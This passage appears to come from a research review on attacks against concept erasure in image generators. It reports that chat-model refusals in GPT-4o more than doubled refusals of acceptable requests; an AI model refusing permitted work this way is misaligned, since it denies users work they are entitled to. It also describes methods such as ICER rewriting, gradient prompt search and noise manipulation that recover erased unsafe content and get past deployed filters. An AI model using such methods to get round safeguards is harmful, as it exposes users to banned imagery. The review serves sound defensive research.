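| P4D | 37.96% | 30.56% | 13.89% | 19% | 63% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 38.89% | 30.56% | 14.35% | 21% | 63% |
| SneakyPrompt | 17.14% | 7.01% | 4.05% | 59% | 76% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 4.80% | 5.60% | 3.20% | −17% | 33% |
| FLIRT | 38.89% | 24.07% | 11.57% | 38% | 70% |
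| ICER | 61.73% | 42.75% | 23.30% | 31% | 62% |

AdvUnlearn's carry-over to ICER was 62%, close to the 64% for nudity. Its carry-over to P4D was 63%, down from 90% for nudity, so it no longer had an advantage against gradient search. Receler reduced the success of FLIRT and ICER more than that of P4D or UnlearnDiffAtk, even though its own training uses a gradient search. The negative figure for Ring-A-Bell reflects two extra successes among 250 prompts.

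For styles and objects, AdvUnlearn again did better against P4D than against ICER. The carry-over was 93% for P4D and 83% for ICER with Van Gogh's style, 96% and 74% with churches, and 78% and 68% with parachutes. For FLIRT, it ranged from 50% with churches to 100% with parachutes. The lists had at most a few dozen prompts per concept, so only the repeated gap between P4D and ICER should be given much weight.

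Together, the results suggest that a developer who has hardened a model against gradient search should expect a strong rewriting attack to keep at least a third of its former success. The model's improvement against gradient search itself varies by concept.

### Longer searches

The main nudity results come from runs of 2,000 iterations, and both FLIRT and ICER were still finding new successes when those runs ended. Chin and colleagues therefore let both continue until 300 iterations in a row produced nothing new. They also ran ICER through the list once, with five attempts per prompt.

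| Attack and search length | ESD | AdvUnlearn | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICER, one pass | 24.25% | 7.08% | 71% |
| ICER, 2,000 iterations | 48.71% | 17.60% | 64% |
| ICER, until 300 failures in a row | 60.94% | 27.25% | 55% |
| FLIRT, 2,000 iterations | 34.55% | 6.22% | 82% |
| FLIRT, until 300 failures in a row | 47.85% | 14.81% | 69% |

The longer search helped most, proportionally, against the hardened model, AdvUnlearn. FLIRT's successes there more than doubled, from 29 prompts to 69, while on ESD they rose by about two-fifths, from 161 to 223. Some of AdvUnlearn's apparent robustness was therefore only a delay in finding prompts that worked.

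A simple model shows why this happens. Suppose each attempt on a prompt has an independent chance p of success. After n attempts, the attack has succeeded with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If hardening lowers p from 10% to 2%, carry-over changes with the number of attempts as follows:

| Attempts per prompt | Success on baseline | Success on hardened model | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 80% |
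| 10 | 65% | 18% | 72% |
| 30 | 96% | 45% | 53% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 87% | 13% |

As the search continues, the attack success rate against the baseline soon nears its maximum, while the rate against the hardened model keeps rising. Real searches are less regular than this simplified model assumes, since some prompts may never work and ICER learns from its earlier successes. But a carry-over figure still means little without a search length. A defender who can limit attempts, for example by suspending accounts after repeated blocked requests, benefits more from the same hardening than one who releases the weights.

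The stopping rule probably also makes the hardened model look more robust than it is. If each iteration has a 1% chance of finding something new, the chance of 300 straight failures from any given point is about 5%. If each iteration has a 0.5% chance, that rises to 22%. New successes are rarer on AdvUnlearn, so the search there is more likely to stop while successes remain to be found.

ICER's lead over the other attacks doesn't seem to come from making more attempts. In the 2,000-iteration test, it made at most 30 attempts per prompt, while P4D evaluated about 60 candidates, UnlearnDiffAtk 50 and SneakyPrompt up to 60. Chin and colleagues also found that ICER took 6 to 8 minutes per prompt, compared with 18 to 21 for P4D.

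### Why the percentages are hard to interpret

ESD changes the denoiser and AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. In AdvUnlearn's ablations, carry-over to UnlearnDiffAtk is 71% for the text-encoder version and 12% for the denoiser version. Much of the apparent benefit of adversarial training could therefore come from changing the text encoder rather than the denoiser.

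Receler is a closer match for ESD because its modules are inside the denoiser, and much less of its robustness carried over. But it protects other content differently from ESD, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the training attack either.

The way Chin and colleagues selected their test prompts also affects the comparison. They began with 854 I2P prompts for nudity and 723 for violence, and kept only the 466 and 216 that, without an attack, produced no unsafe pictures on any of the six defended models. This ensures that every success comes from the search, but it also removes prompts that would have counted against the weaker models. If ESD failed on more of the removed prompts than AdvUnlearn did, the full list would show a higher carry-over.

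The check on the pictures' meaning affects the attacks unequally. FLIRT and ICER used it during the search, so an attempt that strayed from the original request could lead to another attempt. For the other attacks, Chin and colleagues applied the check afterwards and discarded whatever failed. On one system, the check cut PEZ's success rate from 72.75% to 9.87% and ICER's from 80.19% to 57.37%. The researchers also built the check into P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and SneakyPrompt, but this didn't consistently improve those attacks. The check could distort measurements of carry-over by removing a different share of successes on each model. If a hardened model produced an unsafe picture unrelated to the request, the attack would count as a failure.

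Errors by the image classifier can make carry-over look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose the true success rate falls from 50% to 5%, a carry-over of 90%. If the classifier flags every unsafe picture but also 5% of safe ones, the measured rates are 52.5% and 9.75%, and carry-over appears to be 81%. Now suppose it flags no safe pictures, but catches 90% of unsafe pictures from the baseline and only 30% from the hardened model, whose unsafe pictures may be less explicit. The measured rates are then 45% and 1.5%, and carry-over appears to be 97%.

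Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, found both kinds of error. They labelled about 1,300 pictures by hand, most of them from commercial systems. NudeNet, which Chin's and Cao's teams both used to detect nudity, found only 8% of the real violations from DALL·E 3 and 24% of those from GPT-Image-2. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ran RPG-RT against DALL·E 3, 17 of 33 prompts succeeded according to NudeNet, but a classifier calibrated on human labels classified only 3 pictures from 990 requests as violations.

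This casts particular doubt on RPG-RT's 40.35% success rate against AdvUnlearn, because RPG-RT learns from NudeNet's outputs over several rounds. If false alarms make up a larger share of its successes on AdvUnlearn than on ESD, the real carry-over is higher than 36%. Nobody has published human labels for those pictures, so the size of the error is unknown.

### Defences that change places

Recent tests show that robustness doesn't carry over evenly, since different attacks rank defences in different orders. *BARRIER* (2026) presents an erasure method that trains without attacks and limits how far training can change a layer's responses outside the region linked to the erased concept. The table gives the success rates of three attacks on nudity, with the carry-over from undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 in brackets.

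| Defence | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.27% | 90.52% | 94.73% |
| ESD | 43.15% (52%) | 35.79% (60%) | 86.31% (9%) |
| RECE | 53.08% (41%) | 9.47% (90%) | 46.31% (51%) |
| BARRIER | 37.89% (58%) | 16.84% (81%) | 13.68% (86%) |
| AdvUnlearn | 3.40% (96%) | 0% (100%) | 66.31% (30%) |
| STEREO | 4.21% (95%) | 2.10% (98%) | 4.21% (96%) |

AdvUnlearn was the best of these defences against UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell, but it did worse against CCE than every defence except ESD. BARRIER let through eleven times as many UnlearnDiffAtk attacks as AdvUnlearn, but about a fifth as many CCE attacks. STEREO did well against all three attacks. However, its training searches for embeddings that bring the concept back, much as CCE does, so CCE is hardly a held-out attack for STEREO.

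The attack success rates against AdvUnlearn in this test differ greatly from those in the original AdvUnlearn paper. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 3.40% of the time here, compared with 21.13% in that paper, and CCE succeeded 66.31% of the time, compared with 39.44%. The two papers used different test setups, so combining a baseline from one with a result from the other would give a carry-over figure with no clear meaning.

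Which of two defences works better can depend on the attack, even when both attacks supply ordinary text. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared their own method, ConceptACP, with SAeUron, which suppresses features linked to a concept while the picture forms. On SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, MMA-Diffusion's prompts succeeded 11.50% of the time against SAeUron and 16.60% against ConceptACP. UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts succeeded 18.11% of the time against SAeUron and 5.97% against ConceptACP. Only 36.61% of the UnlearnDiffAtk prompts worked on undefended SDXL-Turbo, because such prompts transfer poorly between models. The test therefore gives little evidence of how either defence would withstand a fresh search.

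Even a small change to the search method can reverse which of two defenses is more robust. Two versions of P4D run a gradient search with the same aim, but one inserts tokens into a prompt and the other replaces the whole prompt. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the version that inserts tokens succeeded 29.12% of the time against ESD and 7.40% against AlignGuard, which trains on pairs of safe and unsafe pictures. The version that replaces the prompt succeeded 32.14% of the time against ESD and 40.70% against AlignGuard.

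The largest reversal in Chin and colleagues' results is for violent content. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 38.89% of the time against ESD and never against RECE, so RECE would look like a complete solution if this were the only attack tested. But ICER succeeded almost as often against RECE (58.11%) as against ESD (61.73%), and PEZ, usually the weakest attack, succeeded more often against RECE (36.57%) than against ESD (4.63%). A search can fail every time for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a gradient that gives it no useful direction, so a result of zero should be checked with a second attack before anyone relies on it.

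Some attacks don't change the text at all. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark, M-ErasureBench, in which many defences that resisted text prompts failed against learned embeddings or against starting noise recovered from a picture. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) develops IVO, an attack that manipulates the starting noise. It starts from noise that would lead the original model to a picture of the erased concept, then adjusts the noise until the hardened model's prediction is close to the original's. IVO brought concepts back in models hardened with ESD and with STEREO, the defence that had done well against all three attacks in *BARRIER*. Like CCE, IVO needs more access than most online services give users.

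### A grid of training and test attacks

A cleaner experiment would harden copies of one model on different attacks, then run every attack against every copy. The results form a grid with training attacks as rows and test attacks as columns. Each cell contains

C(i, j) = 1 − s(i, j) / s(0, j)

where s(i, j) is the success rate of attack j on the copy hardened with attack i, and s(0, j) is its success rate on a control copy. The control should train on ordinary unsafe prompts instead of attack prompts, with everything else unchanged. C(i, j) then measures what the attack data add to ordinary safety training, which no comparison between ESD and AdvUnlearn can do.

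The diagonal cells show how well hardening works against the attack that supplied the training prompts, and the other cells show how well it carries over to different attacks. Dividing an off-diagonal cell by the diagonal cell for the same target attack gives the fraction of protection that carries over. For example, if training on FLIRT's prompts cuts FLIRT's success by 60% and training on P4D's prompts cuts it by 45%, the P4D prompts give three-quarters of the protection that FLIRT's own prompts give.

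The fine-tuning experiment with DREAM had this shape, but its developers replayed stored prompts and didn't hold image quality constant. A better grid would keep the following the same in every row:

- the original model, the part of it that the defender trains, and the training method
- the number of distinct training prompts, their mix of subjects, and the retained harmless prompts
- image quality, for example by choosing the strength of training so that every copy makes equally few mistakes on harmless requests
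- the starting prompts for the test, none of which should have produced any training data

Within each column, the attack should have the same search budget on every copy, and the researchers should report its success at several attempt limits. People should also label a sample of pictures from each cell, because the classifier may miss more on some copies than on others.

P4D, SneakyPrompt, FLIRT and ICER would cover the main families of attack. Besides one copy for each attack and the control, the grid should include four copies that each train on three attacks, with a different one left out each time. Those rows are the most useful in practice, because a company will usually have data from several attacks and need to know how its system would withstand a new one.

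The test needs several hundred starting prompts to estimate carry-over precisely. If an attack's success rate falls from 50% to 10%, the carry-over is 80%. With 100 prompts, the 95% range for that estimate is about 63% to 89%. With 466 prompts, the number in Chin and colleagues' nudity test, it narrows to 73% to 85%. At the speeds they measured, the four attacks together take about 44 minutes per prompt, so testing nine copies on 466 prompts would take roughly 3,000 hours on one graphics card, or 16 days on eight.

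## Why does some robustness carry over and some not?

The best-supported explanation is that hardening usually blocks some of the inputs that produce a concept but leaves the model able to draw it, so an attacker who searches the hardened model can often find another input that works. The size of the space an attack searches also matters, as does whether it produces fluent text or strings of odd tokens, but neither difference predicts all of the published results.

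Researchers can check each explanation's prediction only with results from the same test. Published success rates for UnlearnDiffAtk against ESD on nudity range from 17% to 96%. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of comparing erasure methods to differences in datasets, measures and settings. The paper's released software runs twelve methods through the same nine measures, including three attacks. Because published tests differ, each comparison below uses results from a single paper where possible.

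### Larger and smaller search spaces

A text encoder first replaces each token with an embedding, so every prompt that a user can type is also a point in embedding space. Most points in that space correspond to no prompt. If T is the set of points that users can reach by typing and E is the whole space, then

highest risk in E ≥ highest risk in T

where a point's risk is its chance of producing an unsafe picture. A model that is safe everywhere in E is safe for every prompt, but a model that is safe for every prompt may still fail elsewhere in E. Training against continuous attacks should therefore help against token attacks more than the reverse.

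AdvUnlearn and STEREO broadly fit this prediction, since both train against continuous vectors and resist most attacks that use typed prompts. The prediction also implies that searching for an embedding is at least as effective as searching for tokens, and two papers allow a comparison. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, erased ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, erased nudity from the same model. Both used UnlearnDiffAtk to search for tokens and a form of textual inversion, which learns a new embedding from pictures, to search for embeddings.

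| Method | Objects and styles, token search | Objects and styles, embedding search | Nudity, token search | Nudity, embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 26.8% | 71.2% | 92% | 79% |
| ESD | 16.6% | 31.8% | 92% | 69% |
| RECE | 7.2% | 58.2% | – | – |
| DUO | – | – | 47% | 1% |
| PPAA | – | – | 83% | 20% |
| STEREO | 3.7% | 6.3% | 8% | 4% |

PPAA is Chatthee and colleagues' own method, and DUO trains the model to prefer safe pictures to unsafe ones. For objects and styles, the embedding search did better than the token search against every method, as predicted. For nudity, the token search did better every time, and against DUO it succeeded 47% of the time while the embedding search almost always failed.

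The inequality still holds, because it compares the best point in each space, which a search may not find. The two attacks also differ in that textual inversion learns one embedding for the whole concept, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk searches separately for each prompt and starts from text that already suggests nudity.

Defenders face the same problem during training. RACE trains only against small changes to the concept's embedding, and AdvUnlearn only against vectors placed in front of the concept's name. A fluent sentence that never names the concept could lie far from both regions. RECE repeatedly edits the model using embeddings that bring the concept back, yet textual inversion still recovered it 58.2% of the time. Training on a few embeddings therefore protects only part of the embedding space.

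These experiments don't test the reverse direction, because none of the methods in the table trained only on typed attack prompts.

### Fluent and garbled text

Attacks also differ in how natural their prompts look. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(word | preceding words))

Chin and colleagues measured the perplexity of prompts from several attacks over windows of eight tokens, using an n-gram model, which predicts each word from a short sequence before it. A perplexity of 100 means that predicting each word was, on average, as hard as guessing among 100 equally likely words.

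| Source of the prompts | Mean perplexity, in thousands |
|---|---|
| ICER | 0.82 |
| I2P, written by people | 3.03 |
| P4D, tokens inserted (P4D-K) | 10.58 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 10.84 |
| SneakyPrompt | 21.82 |
| P4D, whole prompt replaced (P4D-N) | 38.05 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 69.88 |

The table omits PEZ and MMA-Diffusion because the paper gives identical figures for both, which suggests a copying error. Even the prompts written by people have high perplexity, probably because many are lists of tags. ICER's language model writes text that is more predictable than these prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk and the inserting version of P4D keep most of a human-written prompt, so their prompts have lower perplexity than those from attacks that replace it entirely.

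If style explains carry-over, a defence trained on garbled text should stop garbled attacks and miss fluent ones. This is most plausible for prompt filters. Chin and colleagues took 128 ICER prompts that had each worked on four hardened models and tried them on other systems, along with prompts from other attacks. On the open model SDXL, P4D's prompts succeeded 94% of the time and ICER's 87%. ICER's prompts did better on two commercial services with content moderation, succeeding 36% of the time on DALL·E 3 and 41% on Midjourney, compared with 11% and 22% for P4D's.

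Prompt style is a weaker explanation for why robustness does or doesn't carry over in hardened image models. AdvUnlearn trains against continuous vectors that correspond to no text, so it can't learn to recognise garbled wording directly. It also reduced the success of FLIRT and Ring-A-Bell by about the same amount, although FLIRT's prompts are ordinary sentences and Ring-A-Bell's are the least natural in the table.

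An ablation of ICER separates style from what the search learns. In one version, the language model always imitated the same three hand-written examples, while in the other it imitated examples from a growing store of earlier attempts (experience replay). Both versions used the same language model and went through the list of 466 prompts once, with five attempts per prompt. Against AdvUnlearn, fixed examples produced 18 successes and replay produced 33. Against ESD, they produced 71 and 113.

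The two versions probably wrote equally fluent prompts, but the one with replay used more varied strategies. Chin and colleagues had another language model label the strategy behind each successful prompt, then calculated an effective number of strategies, which is low when a few strategies account for most of the prompts. It was 1.61 with fixed examples, 5.41 with replay and 2.21 for P4D, so a fluent attack can be more repetitive than a garbled one like P4D. DREAM's fine-tuning experiment also suggested that variety matters.

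### Suppression without removal

A model may stop drawing a concept because training has removed its ability to do so, or only because the usual words no longer prompt it to. Lu and colleagues call the first destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. With avoidance, the concept should return when the model receives a hint from a source other than the prompt.

To test this, they had the original model run the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps for a picture of the erased concept, and the hardened model run the rest. In a separate test, they left the prompt unchanged and added extra noise after each step so that the model would explore more possible pictures. The table gives the share of final pictures that a classifier recognised as the erased concept. The last column gives the share of pictures of unrelated concepts that the classifier still recognised.

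| Method | Token search | Extra noise | Completed after 5 steps | Completed after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 26.8% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD | 16.6% | 27.7% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 7.2% | 13.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 3.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 6.5% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

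RECE fits the avoidance account well. It resisted the token search, but when given pictures that the original model had worked on for 10 steps, it completed the erased concept in almost half of them. Adding noise worked better against ESD than searching for tokens, although the noise test had an advantage because it kept the best picture from several runs. STEREO withstood every test except the later completion test.

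Gradient ascent trains the model to be worse at producing the concept and uses no attack data, yet it was robust in all four tests. It also damaged the model badly, leaving only about half of the pictures of unrelated concepts recognisable, about the same as with STEREO. Thorough removal may therefore carry over broadly because it removes a large region around the concept, including things the defender wanted to keep.

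Deng and colleagues used a similar audit, which Sharma and colleagues had proposed in 2024, to examine newer models. It has four steps:

1. The original model draws a picture of the concept.
2. The auditor adds noise to the picture, going 60% of the way towards pure noise.
3. The hardened model removes the noise with an empty prompt.
4. A classifier estimates its confidence that the result still shows the concept.

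After each method had erased nudity from SDXL, the average confidence was 0.87 for ESD, 0.72 for AdvUnlearn, 0.65 for STEREO and 0.21 for AVCE, Deng and colleagues' own method. But AdvUnlearn and STEREO also resist prompt attacks poorly on SDXL, so those models had not reliably suppressed nudity. An example from Stable Diffusion 1.5 is more informative because adversarial prompts seldom worked after several robust methods had erased "golf ball", but the audit still recovered the features of a golf ball.

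Deng and colleagues attribute this to which parts of the model the methods change. Many change the text encoder or the cross-attention weights that receive the prompt, which make up only 2.23% of the denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A poor audit result is almost inevitable for the text-encoder version of AdvUnlearn, because it keeps the original denoiser and the empty prompt bypasses most of what the training changed.

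The audits can also overstate how much of a concept a model retains, because the auditor supplies part of the answer. In another test, Lu and colleagues had each hardened model fill in a missing part of a picture. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results for every method, including gradient ascent, partly because the results still contained the rest of the original picture. Auditing a model that had never trained on the concept would show how much of the score comes from the supplied image.

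### Training on the noise where the concept survives

A user can supply a different hint just by generating the picture again, which changes the starting noise. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) took 200 prompts about nudity and kept those whose pictures looked safe with the benchmark's fixed starting noise. It then tried 20 other starting noises for each. Nudity returned in 7% of the pictures from ESD, 12% from Receler and 25% from EAP, another erasure method.

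They argue that ordinary erasure wastes much of its training on starting points where the concept wouldn't appear anyway. Their alternative generates pictures from 20 random starting points at each update and has a classifier score them. It then trains only on the four with the highest weights:

weight = A / (average A + γ)

A is the classifier's confidence that the picture shows the erased concept, and γ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The erasure loss stays the same, and training uses no attack prompts. With this change, nudity returned in 2% of ESD's pictures, down from 7%.

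The new sampling also made every model more resistant to the two attacks in the paper. ACE, in the last row, is another erasure method.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell, ordinary noise | Ring-A-Bell, selected noise | UnlearnDiffAtk, ordinary noise | UnlearnDiffAtk, selected noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 45.68% | 35.55% | 76.35% | 23.28% |
| EAP | 53.13% | 32.38% | 21.74% | 15.58% |
| Receler | 1.38% | 0.43% | 19.14% | 11.88% |
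| ACE | 0.20% | 0% | 2.81% | 2.42% |

This is good evidence that the concept had been suppressed but not removed. The training never used an adversarial prompt, but it erased the concept from more starting points, which also left less for the attacks to recover. Damage to the model doesn't seem to explain the result for ESD, whose FID improved slightly, from 18.49 to 18.32.

However, more thorough erasure didn't reduce every attack's success by the same proportion. For ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk's success fell by 70% and Ring-A-Bell's by 22%, while for EAP they fell by 28% and 39%. Suppression explains why a hardened model still contains content that attacks can recover, and AEGIS's account of erasure targets explains why related words survive, but neither explains which attack will succeed.

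### Searching the hardened model again

An attack may also fail because its prompts suit another model. On this account, old prompts should lose much of their effect after hardening, while a new search recovers some of it. Chatthee and colleagues report UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate before and after it searches each hardened model:

| Method | Starting prompts | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26% | 92% |
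| SuMa | 16% | 83% |
| PPAA | 8% | 83% |
| DUO | 2% | 47% |
| STEREO | 0% | 8% |

The search entirely removed PPAA's advantage over SuMa, though PPAA looks twice as safe with fixed prompts. The search also succeeded almost half the time against DUO, which looks almost perfect with fixed prompts.

But the starting prompts are ordinary requests, so these figures measure the effect of searching, not the difference between old and new attack prompts. The tests of the AEIOU prompt filter come closer to measuring that difference. The filter caught nearly all of MMA-Diffusion's old prompts, but a new MMA-Diffusion search found some that got past it.

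A lack of adaptivity may also explain some of the low success rates in Chin and colleagues' comparison. The researchers tried the same Ring-A-Bell and PEZ prompts on every model, so neither attack could adjust to the defence. But P4D searched each hardened model and still rarely succeeded against AdvUnlearn, so a fresh search isn't sufficient.

ICER's experience replay adds another kind of adaptation, because successes on earlier prompts help with later ones. In the nudity test, replay trailed the version with fixed examples for about 140 iterations before overtaking it. The full method favours examples that have helped before, but choosing stored examples at random did almost as well. Against AdvUnlearn, random choice had a success rate of 15.9%, compared with 17.6% for the full method. Most of the benefit came from having the store of examples, which any persistent attacker could build.

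This kind of learning could partly explain why robustness carries over less in longer searches. A test that restarts the attack for every prompt, or stops after a few attempts, measures robustness against an attacker who learns little about the system.

### Broad robustness without attack data

If hardening fails mainly because it leaves the concept in place, a defender might gain broad robustness by describing the concept better, without collecting attacks. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, using a method called CASE.

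Many erasure methods describe a concept by the text encoder's vectors for its name, which stay the same throughout generation. CASE instead records how the denoiser responds to the concept while the picture forms. For nudity, it uses 50 ordinary I2P prompts and no attack outputs:

1. The original model runs each prompt from 10 random starting points, with 10 denoising steps each time.
2. CASE records the output of every cross-attention layer and finds the directions that account for 95% of the variation in each layer.
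3. It changes the layer's weights once to remove those directions, without any gradual training.

The change multiplies the weights by

E = I − P_F · (I − P_R)

The identity matrix I leaves a vector unchanged. P_F picks out the part of a vector that lies in the directions of the concept being removed, and P_R does the same for concepts the defender wants to keep. The formula removes the unwanted concept's directions, except any that the retained concepts depend on. For nudity, Moon and colleagues didn't specify any retained concepts, so the formula becomes I − P_F.

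A separate experiment suggests why the recorded responses help. Moon and colleagues gave a simple classifier six short phrases for a style, character or celebrity, then tested whether it recognised the same concept in more varied prompts. It recognised 12% of these prompts when it used the text encoder's vectors, and 64% when it used the same number of vectors from the denoiser's responses. The denoiser's responses therefore allowed the classifier to recognise many wordings that the defender hadn't supplied.

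Moon and colleagues then attacked models from which each method had erased nudity. The table compares CASE with ESD and with Receler, which trains against continuous attacks. Carry-over is measured against ESD as the baseline.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | ESD | Receler | CASE | Carry-over, Receler | Carry-over, CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Prompt | 95.8% | 93.2% | 34.7% | 3% | 64% |
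| MMA-Diffusion | Prompt | 62.0% | 56.0% | 4.0% | 10% | 94% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Prompt | 24.9% | 20.7% | 2.7% | 17% | 89% |
| CCE | Embedding | 64.1% | 59.2% | 23.2% | 8% | 64% |
| Noise-based probing | Denoising steps | 43.3% | 46.7% | 3.3% | −8% | 92% |

CASE reduced the success of all five attacks by more than 60% without training on any of them, while Receler's adversarial training added little to ESD's robustness. Evidently, a defender doesn't need attack data to protect against changes to the prompt, the embedding and the denoising steps.

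The comparison leaves out AdvUnlearn and STEREO, so it doesn't show that CASE is better than the strongest adversarially trained methods. CASE also had 50 explicit prompts to learn from, while ESD normally learns from the concept's name. Some of those 50 may also appear in UnlearnDiffAtk's standard test, which starts from I2P prompts too. The noise-based results are consistent with only 30 trials, which would mean one success against CASE and 13 against ESD.

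The damage to related concepts was also substantial. On a test of concepts close to nudity in CLIP's vector space, the original model scored 0.609 and CASE scored 0.402. Receler and ESD did worse, at 0.327 and 0.124, but UCE scored higher, at 0.571.

PPAA also leaves out attack data, but its robustness is much less even across attacks. It changes the same cross-attention weights as CASE, but represents the concept by its text embeddings. In Chatthee and colleagues' tests, it reduced CCE's success by 71% compared with ESD, but UnlearnDiffAtk's by only 10%. A developer who tested PPAA with CCE alone would conclude that it was nearly as robust as the methods designed to resist attacks.

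None of the five attacks on CASE uses a language model to rewrite whole prompts, as ICER and RPG-RT do. AdvUnlearn's robustness carried over least to those two attacks, so running them against CASE would show whether it has the same weakness.

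## How do developers of deployed image generators use red-team findings?

Developers mainly use red-team findings to choose which safeguards to add and to build tests they can rerun on later versions. They publish few figures on the effects of these changes. The clearest come from OpenAI, which measured DALL·E 3 before and after adding safeguards in 2023, and from Black Forest Labs, which fine-tuned its FLUX.2 models while an outside company tested them. Neither developer reports attacking the finished system with a new search method, so their figures don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to prompts found that way.

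### DALL·E 3: red teamers and early users

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says that outside experts and a small group of early users tested a prototype before release. Testers found they could get around the prompt filter and produce banned pictures by using harmless words for things that look similar. OpenAI took this as a reason to use several layers of protection. At launch, ChatGPT could refuse a request or rewrite it before passing it to the image model. A classifier and a blocklist also checked the text, and an image checker screened the result.

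The prototype also drew public figures, sometimes when the request didn't name anyone. About 3,500 pictures from the early users' trial showed one. OpenAI responded with more refusals, a longer blocklist, changes to ChatGPT's rewriting and a new image classifier. It then ran two tests:

- On 500 requests for public figures written by GPT-4, the share of pictures that showed one fell from 2.5% to zero.
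- On 500 requests from early users that had seemed likely to produce public figures, 0.7% still did. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image component refused 29.0%, and the rest produced other pictures.

The first test compares results from before and after the changes, but it measures the combined effect of all four. It was also the easier test, because GPT-4's requests asked for public figures more explicitly than the users' did. OpenAI gives no earlier rate for the users' requests, and it had already used the early users' data in choosing the safeguards.

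OpenAI trained the first version of its image checker for sexual content on pictures labelled mostly according to their prompts, so a safe picture could be labelled unsafe because its prompt looked suspicious. OpenAI then relabelled the pictures with a Microsoft image classifier, after checking 1,024 of them by hand to choose the classifier's threshold.

The checker also missed small unsafe areas in otherwise harmless pictures, so OpenAI made training examples by pasting an unsafe image over a fifth of a harmless picture. It pasted harmless images into other copies so that the checker wouldn't treat the pasting itself as a sign of harm.

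| Version of the checker | Unsafe pictures from early users caught | Hard cases caught, out of 64 | Harmless pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 73.5% | 1 | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 83.0% | 7 | 16.9% |
| Relabelled pictures | 89.8% | 24 | 9.6% |
| More relabelled pictures | 92.5% | 31 | 10.6% |
| Pasted pictures added | 92.5% | 41 | 10.4% |
| Three parts of each picture checked | 93.9% | 50 | 10.4% |

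Each row keeps the changes from the rows above, so the table shows what most of the steps added. The last step changed only how the checker processes a picture and needed no retraining.

Results on a separate set of red-team pictures would have given OpenAI little reason to make these changes. The first version already ranked an unsafe picture above a safe one in 98.4% of comparisons on that set, and the version with pasted pictures did so in 98.8%. On the early users' pictures, the figure rose from 63.7% to 85.1%. The checker's main weaknesses were in material that the red-team set barely covered.

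OpenAI also used the checker to steer the image model. When the checker flagged a picture as sexual, the system generated it again, guiding the denoising steps away from whatever had triggered the flag. On prompts chosen because they might produce sexual pictures by accident, the rate of such pictures "dropped to 0.7%", but OpenAI doesn't give the original rate.

### Turning red-team conversations into a test

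OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three tests of the image generator built into the language model GPT-4o. Outside red teamers attacked the generator with whatever tactics they liked, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test that it could rerun. The second test used thousands of conversations that a program wrote to probe each part of OpenAI's content policy, and the third used realistic requests.

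OpenAI ran each test with its prompt and image filters alone, and again with the chat model also free to refuse:

| Test | Unsafe results, filters only | Unsafe results, filters and chat refusals | Acceptable requests refused, filters only | Acceptable requests refused, filters and chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside red teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red teaming | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
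| Realistic requests | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The refusals prevented about a third of the unsafe results in the red teamers' conversations, but more than doubled the share of acceptable requests that the system turned down. On violent, abusive and hateful content, wrongful refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%.

These figures measure the value of one layer, but not whether the red teamers' findings improved the system, since OpenAI gives no results for an earlier version. The filters did somewhat worse on the people's conversations than on the program's, which is a reason to keep testing with both.

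### What each layer catches

Most of the research in the earlier sections hardens one component and attacks that component. In a deployed system, an unsafe picture reaches the user only if the model draws it and every filter misses it:

share of attempts that succeed = (share that produce an unsafe picture) × (share of those pictures that all filters miss)

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives figures for both terms. OpenAI generated pictures from prompts designed to break its rules, had a grading model judge each picture ten times, and checked which layers would have caught the unsafe ones. It tested a standard mode and a thinking mode, in which the system reasons about the request first. The table shows how many unsafe pictures would have reached a user, based on these results.

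| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Unsafe, with no filters | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Unsafe, with the prompt layer only | 156 (5.0%) | 242 (3.5%) |
| Unsafe, with the image layer only | 87 (2.8%) | 107 (1.5%) |
| Unsafe, with both layers | 27 (0.9%) | 58 (0.8%) |

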